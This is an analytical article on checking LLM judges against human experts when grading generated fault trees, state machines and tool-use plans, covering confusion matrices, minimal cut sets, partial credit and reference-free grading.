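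Redundant systems are awkward for this method. "Pump A fails" and "pump B fails" differ by one letter, and "valve fails to open" and "valve fails to close" by one word, so each pair will probably score as near-identical. It's safer to compare the component's tag first, then the failure mode, and then the position in the tree, so that a pump under train A is matched to the reference pump under train A.

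The experts should check and settle the matches before grading starts. If the judge and the experts match separately, they may grade different pairs, and a disagreement in the final table could come from either the matching or the grading. If the judge will do the matching in real use, its matches need their own validation table.

### Choosing the classes

Five classes cover most of what can happen to a node:

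- **Correct:** the node names the same component and failure mode as its reference node.
- **Partly correct:** the component is right but the failure mode is vague or wrong, for example "pump problem" for "pump fails to run".
- **Wrong:** the component doesn't exist in this system, or the failure can't contribute to the event above it.
- **Extra but valid:** no reference node matches, but the cause is credible and within the scope of the analysis.
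- **Missing:** the reference tree has the node and the generated tree doesn't.

A grading scheme without the "extra but valid" class would penalise some tools that are meant to add nodes. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) proposes an assistant that suggests new causes for an existing fault tree and leaves the analyst in charge. Strict grading against that tree would count every useful suggestion as an error. Venkatesh and colleagues found that their expert reference diagrams sometimes included events that the source text never mentioned, which made it hard to tell a valid inference from a hallucination. Experts should therefore grade extra nodes against the description of the system, ideally without knowing whether a model or a colleague proposed them.

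One label per node isn't enough, because each node has a description, a position and often a gate. The table shows four separate checks and their results for the two faulty cooling trees.

| What to grade | Items | Classes | Power omitted | AND replaced by OR |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Event text | Generated nodes | Correct, partly correct, wrong, extra but valid | 8 of 8 correct | 9 of 9 correct |
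| Gate type | Generated nodes with inputs | Correct, wrong | 4 of 4 correct | 3 of 4 correct |
| Parent link | Generated nodes below the top event | Correct, wrong | 7 of 7 correct | 8 of 8 correct |
| Presence | Reference nodes | Found, partly found, missing | 8 of 9 found | 9 of 9 found |

The tree with the wrong gate has 21 labels for text, gates and links, and 20 of them are correct. A judge that approved all 21 would reach 95% agreement and still miss the wrong gate. The checks on text, gates and links therefore each need a separate confusion matrix.

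High accuracy per node is also less reassuring in a large tree. The trees in *JFTA-Bench* average 140 nodes. If 99% of their nodes were correct and the errors were independent, only about one tree in four would have no errors.

### Missing nodes need a second list

A confusion matrix counts only items that both the judge and the expert have labelled. If the items are the generated nodes, nobody labels the missing power failure, because it isn't in the tree. The matrix for that tree has eight nodes in the "correct" row and shows perfect agreement, whether or not the judge noticed the omission. Adding a "missing" row wouldn't help, because no generated node would belong in it.

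The remedy is to also check whether the generated tree contains each node in the reference tree. The experts mark eight of the nine reference nodes as found and the power failure as missing. If the judge marks all nine as found, its error now shows up as a false pass. Matched nodes appear in both lists, so adding the two tables together would count them twice.

The closest published example is *GRID* (2026), which covers the extraction of knowledge graphs (networks of entities joined by labelled relations) from cybersecurity texts. Three reviewers checked an LLM judge and agreed with it on 154 of 191 items (80.6%) that tested whether the generated relations were correct, and on 171 of 187 items (91.4%) that tested whether the reference relations had been found.

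The judge looks better on the reference relations, but the reviewers agreed with only 78.6% of its "found" verdicts and considered the rest of those relations missing. Overall agreement was much higher because the judge was nearly always right when it marked a relation as missing. On the generated relations, by contrast, the reviewers agreed with 87.6% of the judge's acceptances but only 80.6% of its verdicts overall, so they must have overturned a larger share of its rejections.

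*GRID* also reports a combined agreement of 86.0%, but that figure doesn't reveal either weakness. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers saw the judge's verdict and marked whether they agreed with it. In fault-tree work, a judge would overlook a missing power supply by wrongly marking it "found".

### Minimal cut sets

A second list catches omissions, but neither list shows how much a wrong gate matters, so engineers compare the trees' minimal cut sets. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as any set of basic events that together cause the top event, and a minimal cut set as one with no proper subset that is also a cut set.

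Standard fault trees have no NOT gates, so another failure can never repair the system, and any set that contains a cut set is also a cut set. The minimal ones therefore describe the whole logic of the tree. (The format used by *JFTA-Bench* also allows XOR gates, for which this isn't true, because a second failure can switch the output off again.)

A well-known algorithm called MOCUS, which Jahanian explains, finds the minimal cut sets by working down from the top event. It replaces each gate with its inputs, which go on separate rows for an OR gate and stay together on one row for an AND gate. For the cooling system:

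1. The OR gate at the top gives two rows: {power} and {cooling trains}.
2. The AND gate turns {cooling trains} into {train A, train B}.
3. The OR gate for train A splits that row into {pump A, train B} and {heat exchanger A, train B}.
4. The OR gate for train B splits each of those rows again.

The result is five sets: {power}, {pump A, pump B}, {pump A, heat exchanger B}, {heat exchanger A, pump B} and {heat exchanger A, heat exchanger B}. In larger trees, a last step removes any row that contains another row. Adding the probabilities of the sets gives 0.001 + 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0014. This sum, called the rare-event approximation, is never below the exact probability and is very close to it when failures are rare.

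Both errors in the cooling example are obvious in the cut sets. The tree without the power failure recovers 4 of the 5 reference cut sets and has no incorrect ones. The tree with the wrong gate has five cut sets of one event each: power, pump A, heat exchanger A, pump B and heat exchanger B. Only {power} is in the reference, so this tree recovers 1 of 5.

Comparing cut sets also avoids penalising a tree only for having a different shape. Suppose a model puts the power failure under each train instead of directly under the top event. A grader who compares parent links will mark this as an error because the reference places the event elsewhere. But a power failure still disables both trains, and the same five minimal cut sets remain after MOCUS removes the redundant rows, so the model's tree is as correct as the reference.

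This works only if the tree treats the two power failures as one event. If they have different identifiers, software will normally treat them as independent failures that have to coincide. The tree then has nine minimal cut sets, all pairs, and {power} is no longer among them. The top-event probability falls from 0.0014 to about 0.00044, almost as low as if the tree left out the power supply.

Models do produce trees like this. Clegg and colleagues print a corrected tree for an aircraft's cabin air supply in which "Engine 1 bleed fail" appears under two machines with different identifiers. A node-by-node grader could reasonably mark both as correct. The *JFTA-Bench* format can avoid this problem with a link node that points to an event already defined elsewhere in the tree.

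### The Idaho method

Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Idaho National Laboratory, proposed minimal cut sets as the standard for grading generated fault trees in July 2026. Their method has four steps:

1. Standardise the event names in the generated tree and in the expert's reference tree.
2. Compute the minimal cut sets of both.
3. Count the sets that match exactly, and calculate precision (the share of generated sets that are in the reference), recall (the share of reference sets that were generated) and F1, which combines them.
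4. For each unmatched set, find the most similar unmatched set in the other tree.

The last step measures similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of events two sets share divided by the number of distinct events in the two sets combined. In the cooling tree with the wrong gate, {pump A} has a Jaccard index of 1/2 with {pump A, pump B}. This doesn't change the score, but an analyst can see from it that the generated set contains a correct event and is missing pump B. The index would be even more useful for the wheel brakes. If the reference requires three systems to fail and the generated tree only two, hardly any sets can match exactly, and a score near zero wouldn't show that one missing branch caused all the mismatches.

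Kim and colleagues give no results in the paper and leave the comparison with expert-built trees for nuclear systems to future work. At the same conference, Kim and Kim, in *Fault Tree Automation Through a Constraint-Driven Large Language Model*, reported comparing cut sets and top-event probabilities with expert-verified analyses. They claim expert-level accuracy in the abstract but give no figures there.

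### How much depends on the names

Exact matching makes the score very sensitive to the first step. Suppose that a model generates the cooling tree perfectly, and that only the treatment of names varies:

| Treatment of names | Cut sets in the generated tree | Reference cut sets recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| All names matched | 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The name of pump A not recognised | 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Both pumps in the generated tree given one name | 3 | 2 of 5 |
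| Each pump failure split in the reference into "fails to start" and "fails to run" | 5 | 2 of 10 |

Missing one synonym makes two cut sets fail to match, more than the omitted power supply did. Giving both pumps the same name is worse, because they then count as one pump whose failure alone defeats both trains. If the naming step made this mistake in both trees, all the cut sets would match again, and the comparison could no longer show whether the model had distinguished the two pumps.

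In the last row, the reference is more detailed than the generated tree, which isn't really a naming error. Whether "pump fails" is detailed enough depends on the purpose of the analysis. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by restricting their system to a fixed list of failure modes and keeping a database of alternative names. That should work well within one organisation, but it will help less with a tree from a model that wasn't given the list.

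Software can compute cut sets exactly, so there is little reason to ask a language model for them. An LLM judge is most useful for deciding whether "circulation pump 1" and "pump A" are the same event, or whether an extra cause is credible, because both decisions take some knowledge of the system. But the table shows that a few wrong matches can ruin a perfect tree's score, so the judge's matches need checking against an expert's before anyone relies on the cut-set figures.

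### Why York found no objective measure

Clegg and colleagues had their GPT-4 tool analyse four systems, 15 to 20 times each. Most analyses took 5 to 10 correction attempts, and some were still wrong afterwards. The team counted wrong gates and omitted events but chose not to turn the counts into a quality score.

Errors in a fault tree vary in importance. Choosing AND instead of OR can be critical, but so can leaving out a basic event, and how much either error matters depends on where it occurs. The intermediate events are partly a matter of taste, since analysts choose them to help the reader. Few system descriptions and few experts were available, and the team expected even a panel's verdict to be subjective.

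Comparing cut sets solves some of these problems. Intermediate events don't appear in cut sets, so differences of taste about them don't affect the comparison, and the effect of a wrong gate depends on its position, as it should. But counting cut sets gives them all equal weight, although they are seldom equally important. In the cooling example, {power} is one of five cut sets but accounts for about 70% of the top event's probability. F1 is 0.89 for the tree that omits it and 0.20 for the tree with the wrong gate, although the omission is arguably the more dangerous error.

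The safety function in Jahanian is a more extreme case. It has seven minimal cut sets, and the set in which both valves fail accounts for about 95% of the top event's probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. A generated tree that omitted the valves would recover six of the seven sets but understate the probability by a factor of about 22.

Weighting the sets by probability corrects this, but only if recall and precision are both weighted. In the cooling example, weighted recall is 29% for the tree without power and 71% for the tree with the wrong gate. The second figure is high because the one set that tree recovers is the most probable, but the tree's weighted precision is about 2% because spurious single-component failures carry most of the weight. Weighting also requires failure data, which may not exist early in a design. Without data, evaluators can at least list single-event sets separately, because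 each is a single point of failure.

None of this shows whether the reference tree is the right model of the system, so that part of York's objection still stands. Cut sets also don't show whether a tree is readable. Clegg and colleagues used their trees as a visual aid for finding mistakes, and a tree with misleading intermediate labels would be poor for that purpose even if its cut sets were perfect, so it is still worth grading the event text.

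### Asking a model to check the logic

Sometimes the judge has only a description of the system, with no reference tree, and has to check the logic itself. Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), in *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, tried this at the French utility EDF. Their system had three components and needed two to work, so it failed if any two failed. The correct tree has an AND gate for each of the three pairs. They gave Microsoft Copilot a tree with one pair missing and asked it to look for an error.

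Copilot found no errors at first. When the researchers changed "two out of three components are necessary" to "any two out of three", it immediately identified the missing pair. That one word in the description turned a false pass into a correct rejection. According to a footnote, newer models got all the paper's examples right on the first attempt, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. The test is still a good one, and an evaluator can run it on any judge by rewording the descriptions and counting how many verdicts change.

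Copilot also made a mistake that the paper doesn't discuss. It read the gate joining components A and B as meaning that both work, but the events in a fault tree are failures. The mistake is harmless here because the system works if any two components work and fails if any two fail, so the same three pairs appear either way. But with the two cooling trains, a judge that read the AND gate as "both trains are needed" would reject the correct gate and accept the wrong one.

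The York experiments suggest that this confusion between success and failure is a common source of wrong gates. The description of the cabin air supply said that both air-conditioning packs "need to be working", so the supply fails if either pack fails, and the gate should be OR. GPT-4 kept choosing AND, even after correctly describing how the packs worked. The team then made up similar examples, and GPT-4 got none of them right. It also made the opposite error, always putting an OR gate over the two gas-leak sensors where an AND gate belonged.

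Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by having the language model describe how the system works and using fixed rules to choose the gates. Components in series get an OR gate, since any one failure stops the system, and redundant trains get an AND gate. The same split would suit grading, with fixed rules checking the gates. If the evaluators want a judge to check them instead, the test set should include series and redundant arrangements, because a two-out-of-three system has the same logic for success and failure and so can't show whether the judge has confused the two.

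Rychkov and colleagues end their experiment by asking what error-detection rate (the catch rate) would make such a reviewer worthwhile, and how many false alarms (the share of false fails) engineers could tolerate. They give no values for either.

### No published matrix for fault-tree nodes

As of December 2026, no published study appears to include a confusion matrix of judge and expert labels for fault-tree nodes. Some studies are similar enough that a reader could mistake them for one that does.

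*JFTA-Bench* uses fault trees and an LLM judge, but the judge grades a simulated user's replies, not the fault trees. The benchmark simulates a maintenance conversation in which an assistant model questions a user to locate a fault, and another model plays the user. GPT-4o graded the user's replies for vagueness, from 0 to 3, and for naturalness, from 0 to 2, and the paper compares the judge with humans on 50 examples. The benchmark uses rules to check whether the assistant found the right faults.

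Two people and GPT-4o scored four versions of the simulated user, and all three put the same version first and the untrained one last. Their scores were otherwise quite far apart. The untrained version averaged 2.94 out of 5 from one person, 1.54 from the other and 1.57 from GPT-4o. These averages don't show whether GPT-4o and the people agreed on any particular reply.

The table seems to compare average human scores for 50 replies with GPT-4o's averages for a larger set. An average of 50 whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.02, and all the human averages are. GPT-4o's averages include 0.63 and 2.29, which are not multiples of 0.02, and they are identical to its scores in the benchmark's main results.

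*PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark on predicting equipment failures, had human experts and Claude Sonnet 4.0 rate whole test scenarios, not nodes, using the same four-point rubrics. Krippendorff's alpha between Claude and the experts' consensus was 0.61 on 30 scenarios. Agreement was highest for the correctness of the reference answers (0.71) and lower for difficulty (0.58), which Claude underrated, and realism (0.55), which it overrated.

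### What a node-level study should report

The reference tree needs more than one author. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the same auxiliary feedwater system, from the Grohnde nuclear plant in Germany. Two or three teams would be enough for a validation study if they build their trees independently. The study should report how many minimal cut sets the trees share before the experts reconcile them. If two experts share only 60% of their cut sets, a generated tree that recovers 60% of one expert's sets may be no worse than the other expert's tree.

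Experts then label the generated and reference nodes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The Idaho system already has some of the tooling for this, a screen where analysts mark each extracted element as included, excluded or in need of review. Those marks would serve as human labels if the analysts made them blind.

The study should report a confusion matrix with counts, not only percentages, for each of the four checks: event text, gate type, parent link and presence. Beside each matrix, it should show the same table for two experts, so that readers can see which classes the experts themselves confuse. These are most likely to be "partly correct" and "extra but valid". Another table should show how many of the trees the judge marked error-free have the same cut sets as the reference. A judge could do well on every node-level table and still do badly on this one if its few mistakes are on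 gates near the top of the tree.

Gates need extra care in sampling because there are fewer of them than nodes. If 5% of gates are wrong, fifty trees with eight gates each contain only 20 wrong gates, too few for a precise catch rate. Planting errors in correct trees is an easy way to get more, and swapped gates and omitted shared supplies are the obvious choices. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the study should report them separately.

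An evaluation should also state how the judge received the tree, since the format can determine the result. *JFTA-Bench* gave GPT-5.5 a set of basic faults and asked for the paths that led to them. The model found every path from a structured text version of the tree and none from an image. Among text formats, DeepSeek-V3.2 located faults more accurately from a nested outline than from a list of nodes and edges, and the list took about two and a half times as many tokens.

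## State machines, where judges lose partial credit

*LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment* (Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with human graders on state machines, element by element, and reports confusion matrices, which no study has yet done for fault trees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated nine state machines, which two people and three LLM judges then graded. The McGill and Ottawa team concludes that judges sometimes withhold deserved credit but don't give undeserved credit, and that people can rely on a judge's full marks. The second conclusion is roughly right for these nine machines, but the first is doubtful for at least one judge.

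A state machine describes a system as a set of states with transitions between them. A dishwasher might go from "washing" to "paused" when someone opens the door (the event), but only if the water level is low (the guard). It might also stop its pump during the transition (the action). A composite state contains smaller states. For example, "washing" might contain "heating" and "rinsing". Parallel regions are active at the same time, and a history state records where the system was, so the dishwasher can resume in the middle of its cycle. These are all part of UML, the standard notation for software design.

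### Nine machines and 508 elements

The problems came from an undergraduate course and included a printer, a chess clock and a bread maker. Experts had drawn a reference solution for each, and the team split the solutions into 508 elements of seven types. Each element scored 1 if the generated machine had it right, 0.5 if partly right, and 0 if wrong or missing. The grading sheet had separate rows for surplus elements.

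Two people graded each machine independently and then reconciled their scores by discussion. The LLM judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each received the system description, the reference diagram, the grading sheet and the machine to grade. The prompt included an instruction to accept any design with equivalent behaviour, but no examples of graded work.

The human scores follow from the generation results. Recall was 0.846, so the machines earned 430 of 508 possible points. Precision was 0.956, so those points were spread over 450 elements, two of them surplus. The other 448 lost 18 points between them, which makes 36 half marks, 412 full marks and 60 zeros. The same arithmetic works for each type. The last three columns give each judge's linear weighted kappa with the reconciled human scores:

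| Element type | Elements | Human scores: 1 / 0.5 / 0 | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State | 122 | 105 / 9 / 8 | 0.451 | 0.648 | 0.693 |
| Transition | 180 | 156 / 13 / 11 | 0.551 | 0.529 | 0.655 |
| Action | 103 | 70 / 5 / 28 | 0.507 | 0.602 | 0.548 |
| Guard | 57 | 42 / 7 / 8 | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.720 |
| Composite state | 22 | 20 / 1 / 1 | 0.647 | 0.893 | 0.826 |
| Parallel region | 15 | 13 / 0 / 2 | 0.834 | 0.915 | 0.834 |
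| History state | 9 | 6 / 1 / 2 | 0.553 | 0.614 | 0.612 |
| All | 508 | 412 / 36 / 60 | 0.590 | 0.655 | 0.690 |

The team set a kappa of 0.80 as the threshold for full automation, and no judge reached it overall. But the two humans' agreement with each other exceeded 0.80 on only 43.5% of the problems evaluated, which is consistent with 10 of the 23 machines they graded across all the generation experiments. A judge at 0.69 may therefore be closer to human performance than the threshold suggests. It's hard to say how close, because each human kappa covers a single machine, while the judges' kappas are pooled over nine. The judges also had an easier target, since they were compared with a reconciled score rather than another individual's.

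### Why regions look so reliable

Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues recommend leaving parallel regions to the judges, since all three kappas are above 0.80. But there are only 15 regions, and the kappas seem to include the rows for surplus elements.

The evidence is in a table of how often each judge gave full marks. GPT's rate for history states is 27.8%, which is impossible with nine items (two would be 22.2% and three 33.3%) but is exactly 5 of 18. Across all types the percentages fit 571 rows, or the 508 elements plus 63 surplus rows, one for each type in each problem. For regions, that means 15 elements and nine surplus rows. Claude and Gemini each gave full marks in 45.8% of those 24 rows, or 11, and only one pattern of scores fits both that rate and a kappa of 0.834. For the 15 real regions, it is:

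| Human score | Judge: 1 | Judge: 0 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Kappa for this table is 0.59. Humans and judges all scored the nine surplus rows 0, so including them adds nine agreements to the bottom right cell and raises kappa to 0.83. Much of the apparent agreement about regions is therefore agreement that Claude didn't add any unwanted ones. Both judges caught the two missing regions, but two cases are far too few to justify dropping human review. The surplus rows measure something different from the reference rows, so the two sets need separate matrices, as generated and reference nodes do in a fault tree.

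Actions are the judges' clearest weakness. Humans gave full marks to 70 of the 103 actions, while Claude gave them to about 39, GPT to 58 and Gemini to 53. The team attributes this to descriptions that often leave actions and guards implicit, so a judge has to infer them, as a generator does. This seems plausible, since actions also had the lowest recall in generation (0.704). It doesn't explain the low kappas for states, which are usually explicit. Those kappas are low partly because of a prevalence effect, since 86% of the states were correct.

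*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in UML class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a system and how they relate. Three teaching assistants divided 92 student diagrams between them and scored each on 40 criteria, also with 0, 0.5 or 1. Six open models graded the same diagrams from a text version. They matched the assistants on 97.5% of scores for classes, 84.7% for associations between classes and 82.7% for multiplicities, which specify how many objects can take part in an association. Accuracy was lowest, at 55% to 60%, for three criteria about an entity that the exam text introduced only at the end. Judges seem better at checking whether a named thing is present than whether a relation is right. Only one assistant graded each diagram, though, so some of the disagreement may come from the assistants' own inconsistency.

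### Where the half marks went

The main finding about state machines comes from the middle row of the confusion matrices. These are the row percentages reported in the text, with the human score first:

| Human score | Judge's score | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% | over 85% | over 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72.2% | 44.4% | 63.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 83.9% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

Humans gave half marks to 36 elements. Claude gave no marks to 26 of them (72.2%), Gemini to 23 (63.9%) and GPT to 16 (44.4%). The 95% intervals are about 56% to 84% for Claude and 30% to 60% for GPT, so the ranking of the judges is less certain than the finding that all three often give no marks where humans gave half.

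The judges gave half marks more often than the humans did. Each judge scored between 7.9% and 15.1% of rows as 0.5, or 45 to 86 rows, compared with 36 for the humans. Claude gave at least 45 half marks, and no more than 10 of those can be on elements to which the humans also gave half marks. This looks more like a disagreement about what counts as partly correct than a reluctance to use the middle score. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that judges fall back on a binary choice because the prompt has no example of a 0.5.

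Examples might still help, because they would show the judge what the humans give credit for. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested something close to this on student essays. They added context and three graded examples to a rubric that had none, and had the model score each criterion in a separate call. For the organisation of one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human graders rose from 0.497 with separate calls alone to 0.544 with all the changes, while Llama 3.1's fell from 0.547 to 0.529. Because they added the examples and context together, the effect of the examples alone is unclear.

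Judges can also be too strict when the scale has no middle score. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with expert annotators on whether an answer satisfied each rubric item. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the humans' "violated" labels but only 22% to 49% of their "satisfied" labels. The likely cause, according to the paper, is again that the two groups treat partial fulfilment differently, with humans passing the item and judges failing it. Dropping the 0.5 from a scale may therefore hide the problem without solving it.

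On state machines, more credit is lost on elements that humans considered fully correct than on half marks, which are rare. Claude gave full marks to only 77.5% of those fully correct elements and marked down about 93. These account for at least 46 lost points, while the 26 lost half marks account for 13. Anyone trying to bring Claude closer to the human raters should probably look at the 93 first.

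### Do judges only miss credit?

On balance, the judges missed credit that humans gave. Humans gave 412 full marks, compared with about 333 from Claude, 363 from Gemini and 372 from GPT. But a judge that is too strict on average can still give credit for things that aren't there. GPT gave 0 to only 66.4% of the items that humans scored 0.

GPT appears to have given some credit to a third of the missing or wrong elements, but the surplus rows make this harder to interpret. A third would be about 20 of 60 elements, more than the 16 half marks GPT took away. However, the percentages for GPT and Gemini don't correspond to whole numbers out of 60. They fit 81 and 106 out of 122, which would be the 60 elements and 62 surplus rows. In a surplus row, a score above 0 is a criticism rather than credit, because it means the judge thinks the machine contains an unwanted element.

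GPT's 41 disagreements in this row could therefore be generous, harsh or a mixture. If all of them were on real elements, GPT rejected 19 of the 60 that humans rejected, a catch rate of 32%. If all were on surplus rows, it rejected all 60. Gemini rejected between 44 and 60, a catch rate of 73% to 100%.

Regions show the same ambiguity on a small scale. GPT's figures imply that it accepted all 13 regions that humans accepted and gave 0.5 in two rows where humans gave 0. If those rows are the two missing regions, GPT gave half marks for things that weren't there, but if they are surplus rows, it caught both omissions. The claim that judges don't give credit for missing elements depends on which it was, and a separate matrix for the 508 reference elements would settle the question.

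Not all judges are strict, either. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy*, Qwen3-80B scored lower than the assistant 5.6 times for each time it scored higher, but Gemma3-27b showed almost no overall bias. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, though. Gemma was clearly too generous on several of the hardest criteria, and on one it matched the assistants only 46.7% of the time.

A consistent bias also accumulates when scores are added up. Qwen's average shortfall of 0.087 per criterion comes to about 3.5 points over 40 criteria, which is most of its average error of 4.37 points in the total. This bias didn't cancel out, although *Beyond Grading Accuracy* describes errors on single criteria as tending to do so.

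### Can people rely on a full mark?

Miller, Nadeau and colleagues (2026) propose that people skip the elements a judge scored 1 and review the rest, especially actions, guards, transitions and states. In their conference slides, they write without qualification that "Score 1 assignments are trustworthy". The matrices they show don't establish this, because they give only row percentages, and the reliability of a score of 1 is a column percentage.

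The column percentages can be estimated by combining the row percentages with the totals:

- Claude gave about 333 full marks, and 77.5% of the 412 elements that humans scored 1 is about 319. Its full marks were therefore right about 96% of the time.
- GPT matched the humans on more than 85% of the 412, or at least 351, out of 372 full marks. That is at least 94%.
- Gemini matched on at least 351 out of 363, or about 97%.

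The recommendation works fairly well on these machines. With Claude as the judge, people could skip about two thirds of the elements, and about 14 of the 333 skipped would contain an error.

Humans found fault with 96 of the 508 elements. A reviewer who relied on Claude's full marks would miss those 14, or about 15% of the faulty elements. For GPT, the share could be as high as 22%.

The column percentages are also high in large part because the machines were good. A judge that gave every element full marks would be right 81% of the time. Claude's earlier, single-step machines were worse. By the same arithmetic as before, humans gave full marks to 203 of their 334 elements, or 61%. If the Claude judge accepted correct elements and passed faulty ones at the same rates on these machines, it would give about 157 deserved full marks and 19 undeserved ones, so only 89% would be right. A team that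 adopts this division of labour with a weaker generator should check a sample of the full marks before it stops reviewing them.

### Machines that no human graded

The three judges also graded machines generated by GPT and Gemini, for which there are no human scores. All three gave more full marks than before:

| Judge | Claude's machines | GPT's and Gemini's machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude | 58.5% | 73.1% |
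| GPT | 65.1% | 78.1% |
| Gemini | 63.6% | 77.4% |

Claude was the strictest judge of the machines its own model generated, so there's no sign of self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output. It was also the strictest judge of the other machines, by a slightly smaller margin. The results for GPT's and Gemini's machines are pooled, so it's impossible to tell whether those judges favour themselves.

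Without human scores, a rise in full marks could mean better state machines or more generous grading. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues leave this open, even for actions, where the rise was more than 25 percentage points for every judge. Their numbers suggest that better machines aren't the whole explanation. On Claude's machines, humans gave full marks to 70 actions and the Claude judge to 39, so the judge accepted at most 56% of the actions humans gave full marks. On the other machines, it gave full marks to about 142 of 206 actions. At a 56% acceptance rate, it would have given full marks to only 115, even if all 206 had been correct.

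The Claude judge was therefore probably more generous to actions on the new machines, perhaps because their wording was closer to the reference. Some of the difference could be chance, since the 56% comes from only 70 actions. Still, a judge's error rates measured on one model's output may not hold for another's.

The surplus rows also lower the share of full marks for history states. Half the history rows are surplus rows, where a good machine gets 0, so even perfect machines would get full marks in only 50% of them. History states had the lowest share of full marks in both sets, never above 36.1%, and the team concludes that they are consistently the hardest type. The 36.1% is 13 of 36 rows, or 13 of the 18 actual history states (72%) if none of the full marks fell in surplus rows.

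Half marks also fell to between 4.0% and 6.7% of rows. The team takes this as further evidence that judges default to a binary choice, but half marks would also become rarer if more of the elements were plainly correct.

### When judges are compared with each other

Partial credit also causes most of the disagreement in a much larger study, but that study compares judges with each other. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans for using software tools. A plan is a list of function calls, such as a call to calculate a risk score, and some calls need the results of others. The calls and their dependencies form a graph, so a plan is structured output, much like a fault tree.

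The benchmark has 3,808 tasks, each worded at three levels of difficulty, and five models wrote plans for them. The judges scored every plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, the names of the parameters, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. This matrix shows the two judges that agreed least, as percentages of all their scores. Neither side is human, so it shows how consistent the judges are with each other and not whether either is right:

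| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-OSS-20B: 1 | GPT-OSS-20B: 0.5 | GPT-OSS-20B: 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The two judges in the matrix agreed on about 70% of scores, and 96.8% of their disagreements involved a 0.5. A high share was expected because both judges rarely gave a 0. If each had kept its overall mix of scores but assigned them at random, about 91% of their disagreements would still have involved a 0.5. For the pair that agreed most, the share was 94.7%, compared with about 86% under random assignment.

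The judges here gave full credit where the experts gave partial credit, or the reverse. Unlike the judges of state machines, they hardly ever gave 0 where the experts gave partial credit. A likely reason is that they were prompted to prefer 1.0 unless there was a clear structural violation, and to give 0 only to plans that were mostly wrong. Each score also covered one aspect of a whole plan, and a plan with several calls is more likely to be partly right than a single guard or action.

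Verma and colleagues also tried removing the middle score afterwards. They changed each 0.5 to whichever of 0 or 1 was closer to the correct score, so a 0.5 could never count as a mistake. GPT-OSS-20B, which used 0.5 for 26.5% of its scores, rose from 84.0% to 97.0% and from fifth place to first. The new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.03). Anyone who merges classes should decide beforehand whether 0.5 is a pass or a fail and apply the same rule to every judge.

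High agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels increased judges' agreement with each other but not with humans. A matrix comparing two judges can show that a rubric is ambiguous, but it can't replace a matrix comparing a judge with human labels.

### Taking away the reference answer

The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* graded every plan twice, once with the correct plan in the prompt and once without it. Removing the correct plan raised their average agreement with each other from 79.1% to 92.6%. For Claude and GPT-OSS-20B, it rose from about 70% to 90%. Verma and colleagues attribute the increase to the prompt rather than to real consensus. Without the correct plan to reveal mistakes, the judges mostly followed the instruction to default to a score of 1.0.

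To measure accuracy, they compared the judges' scores with those of a program that checks each plan against the correct one. A judge's alignment is 100% minus its average distance from the program's score. This measure has a convenient property: a judge that gives everything 1.0 has an alignment equal to the average score of the plans. That baseline isn't in the paper's results, but its table of plan quality supplies it. For plans by Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the five models on this benchmark:

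| Difficulty | Full marks for everything | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 96.1% | 94.5–95.7% | 89.0–96.6% |
| Medium | 92.5% | 90.7–92.2% | 86.5–93.6% |
| Hard | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |

Without the reference, no judge did meaningfully better than giving full marks to everything, and all six did slightly worse on the easy and medium tasks. This baseline could be off by about a point because the averages are weighted differently. The judges did beat the baseline on worse plans. On hard tasks planned by GPT-5.4, giving full marks to everything would score 72.9%, and the judges scored 78.4% to 81.2%.

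Verma and colleagues noticed that the judges' alignment scores converge on hard tasks without a reference, mostly between 77% and 82%, and call this a structural ceiling caused mainly by the difficulty of the tasks. The baseline suggests that part of the convergence comes from judges giving nearly everything full marks. Judges that do this will all get nearly the same alignment score, which depends on the quality of the plans.

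One of the paper's experiments fits this reading. Changing the default score from 1.0 to 0.5 raised alignment on hard tasks by 5.6 points for the weakest model's plans but by only 0.4 for Llama-3.3-70B's plans, which usually deserved full marks.

The reference didn't help every judge. On average, it lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, the task needed three calls but the plan had only two. With the reference, Gemini gave full marks for the order of the calls and overlooked the missing step. Without it, Gemini gave 0.5, though for a different reason.

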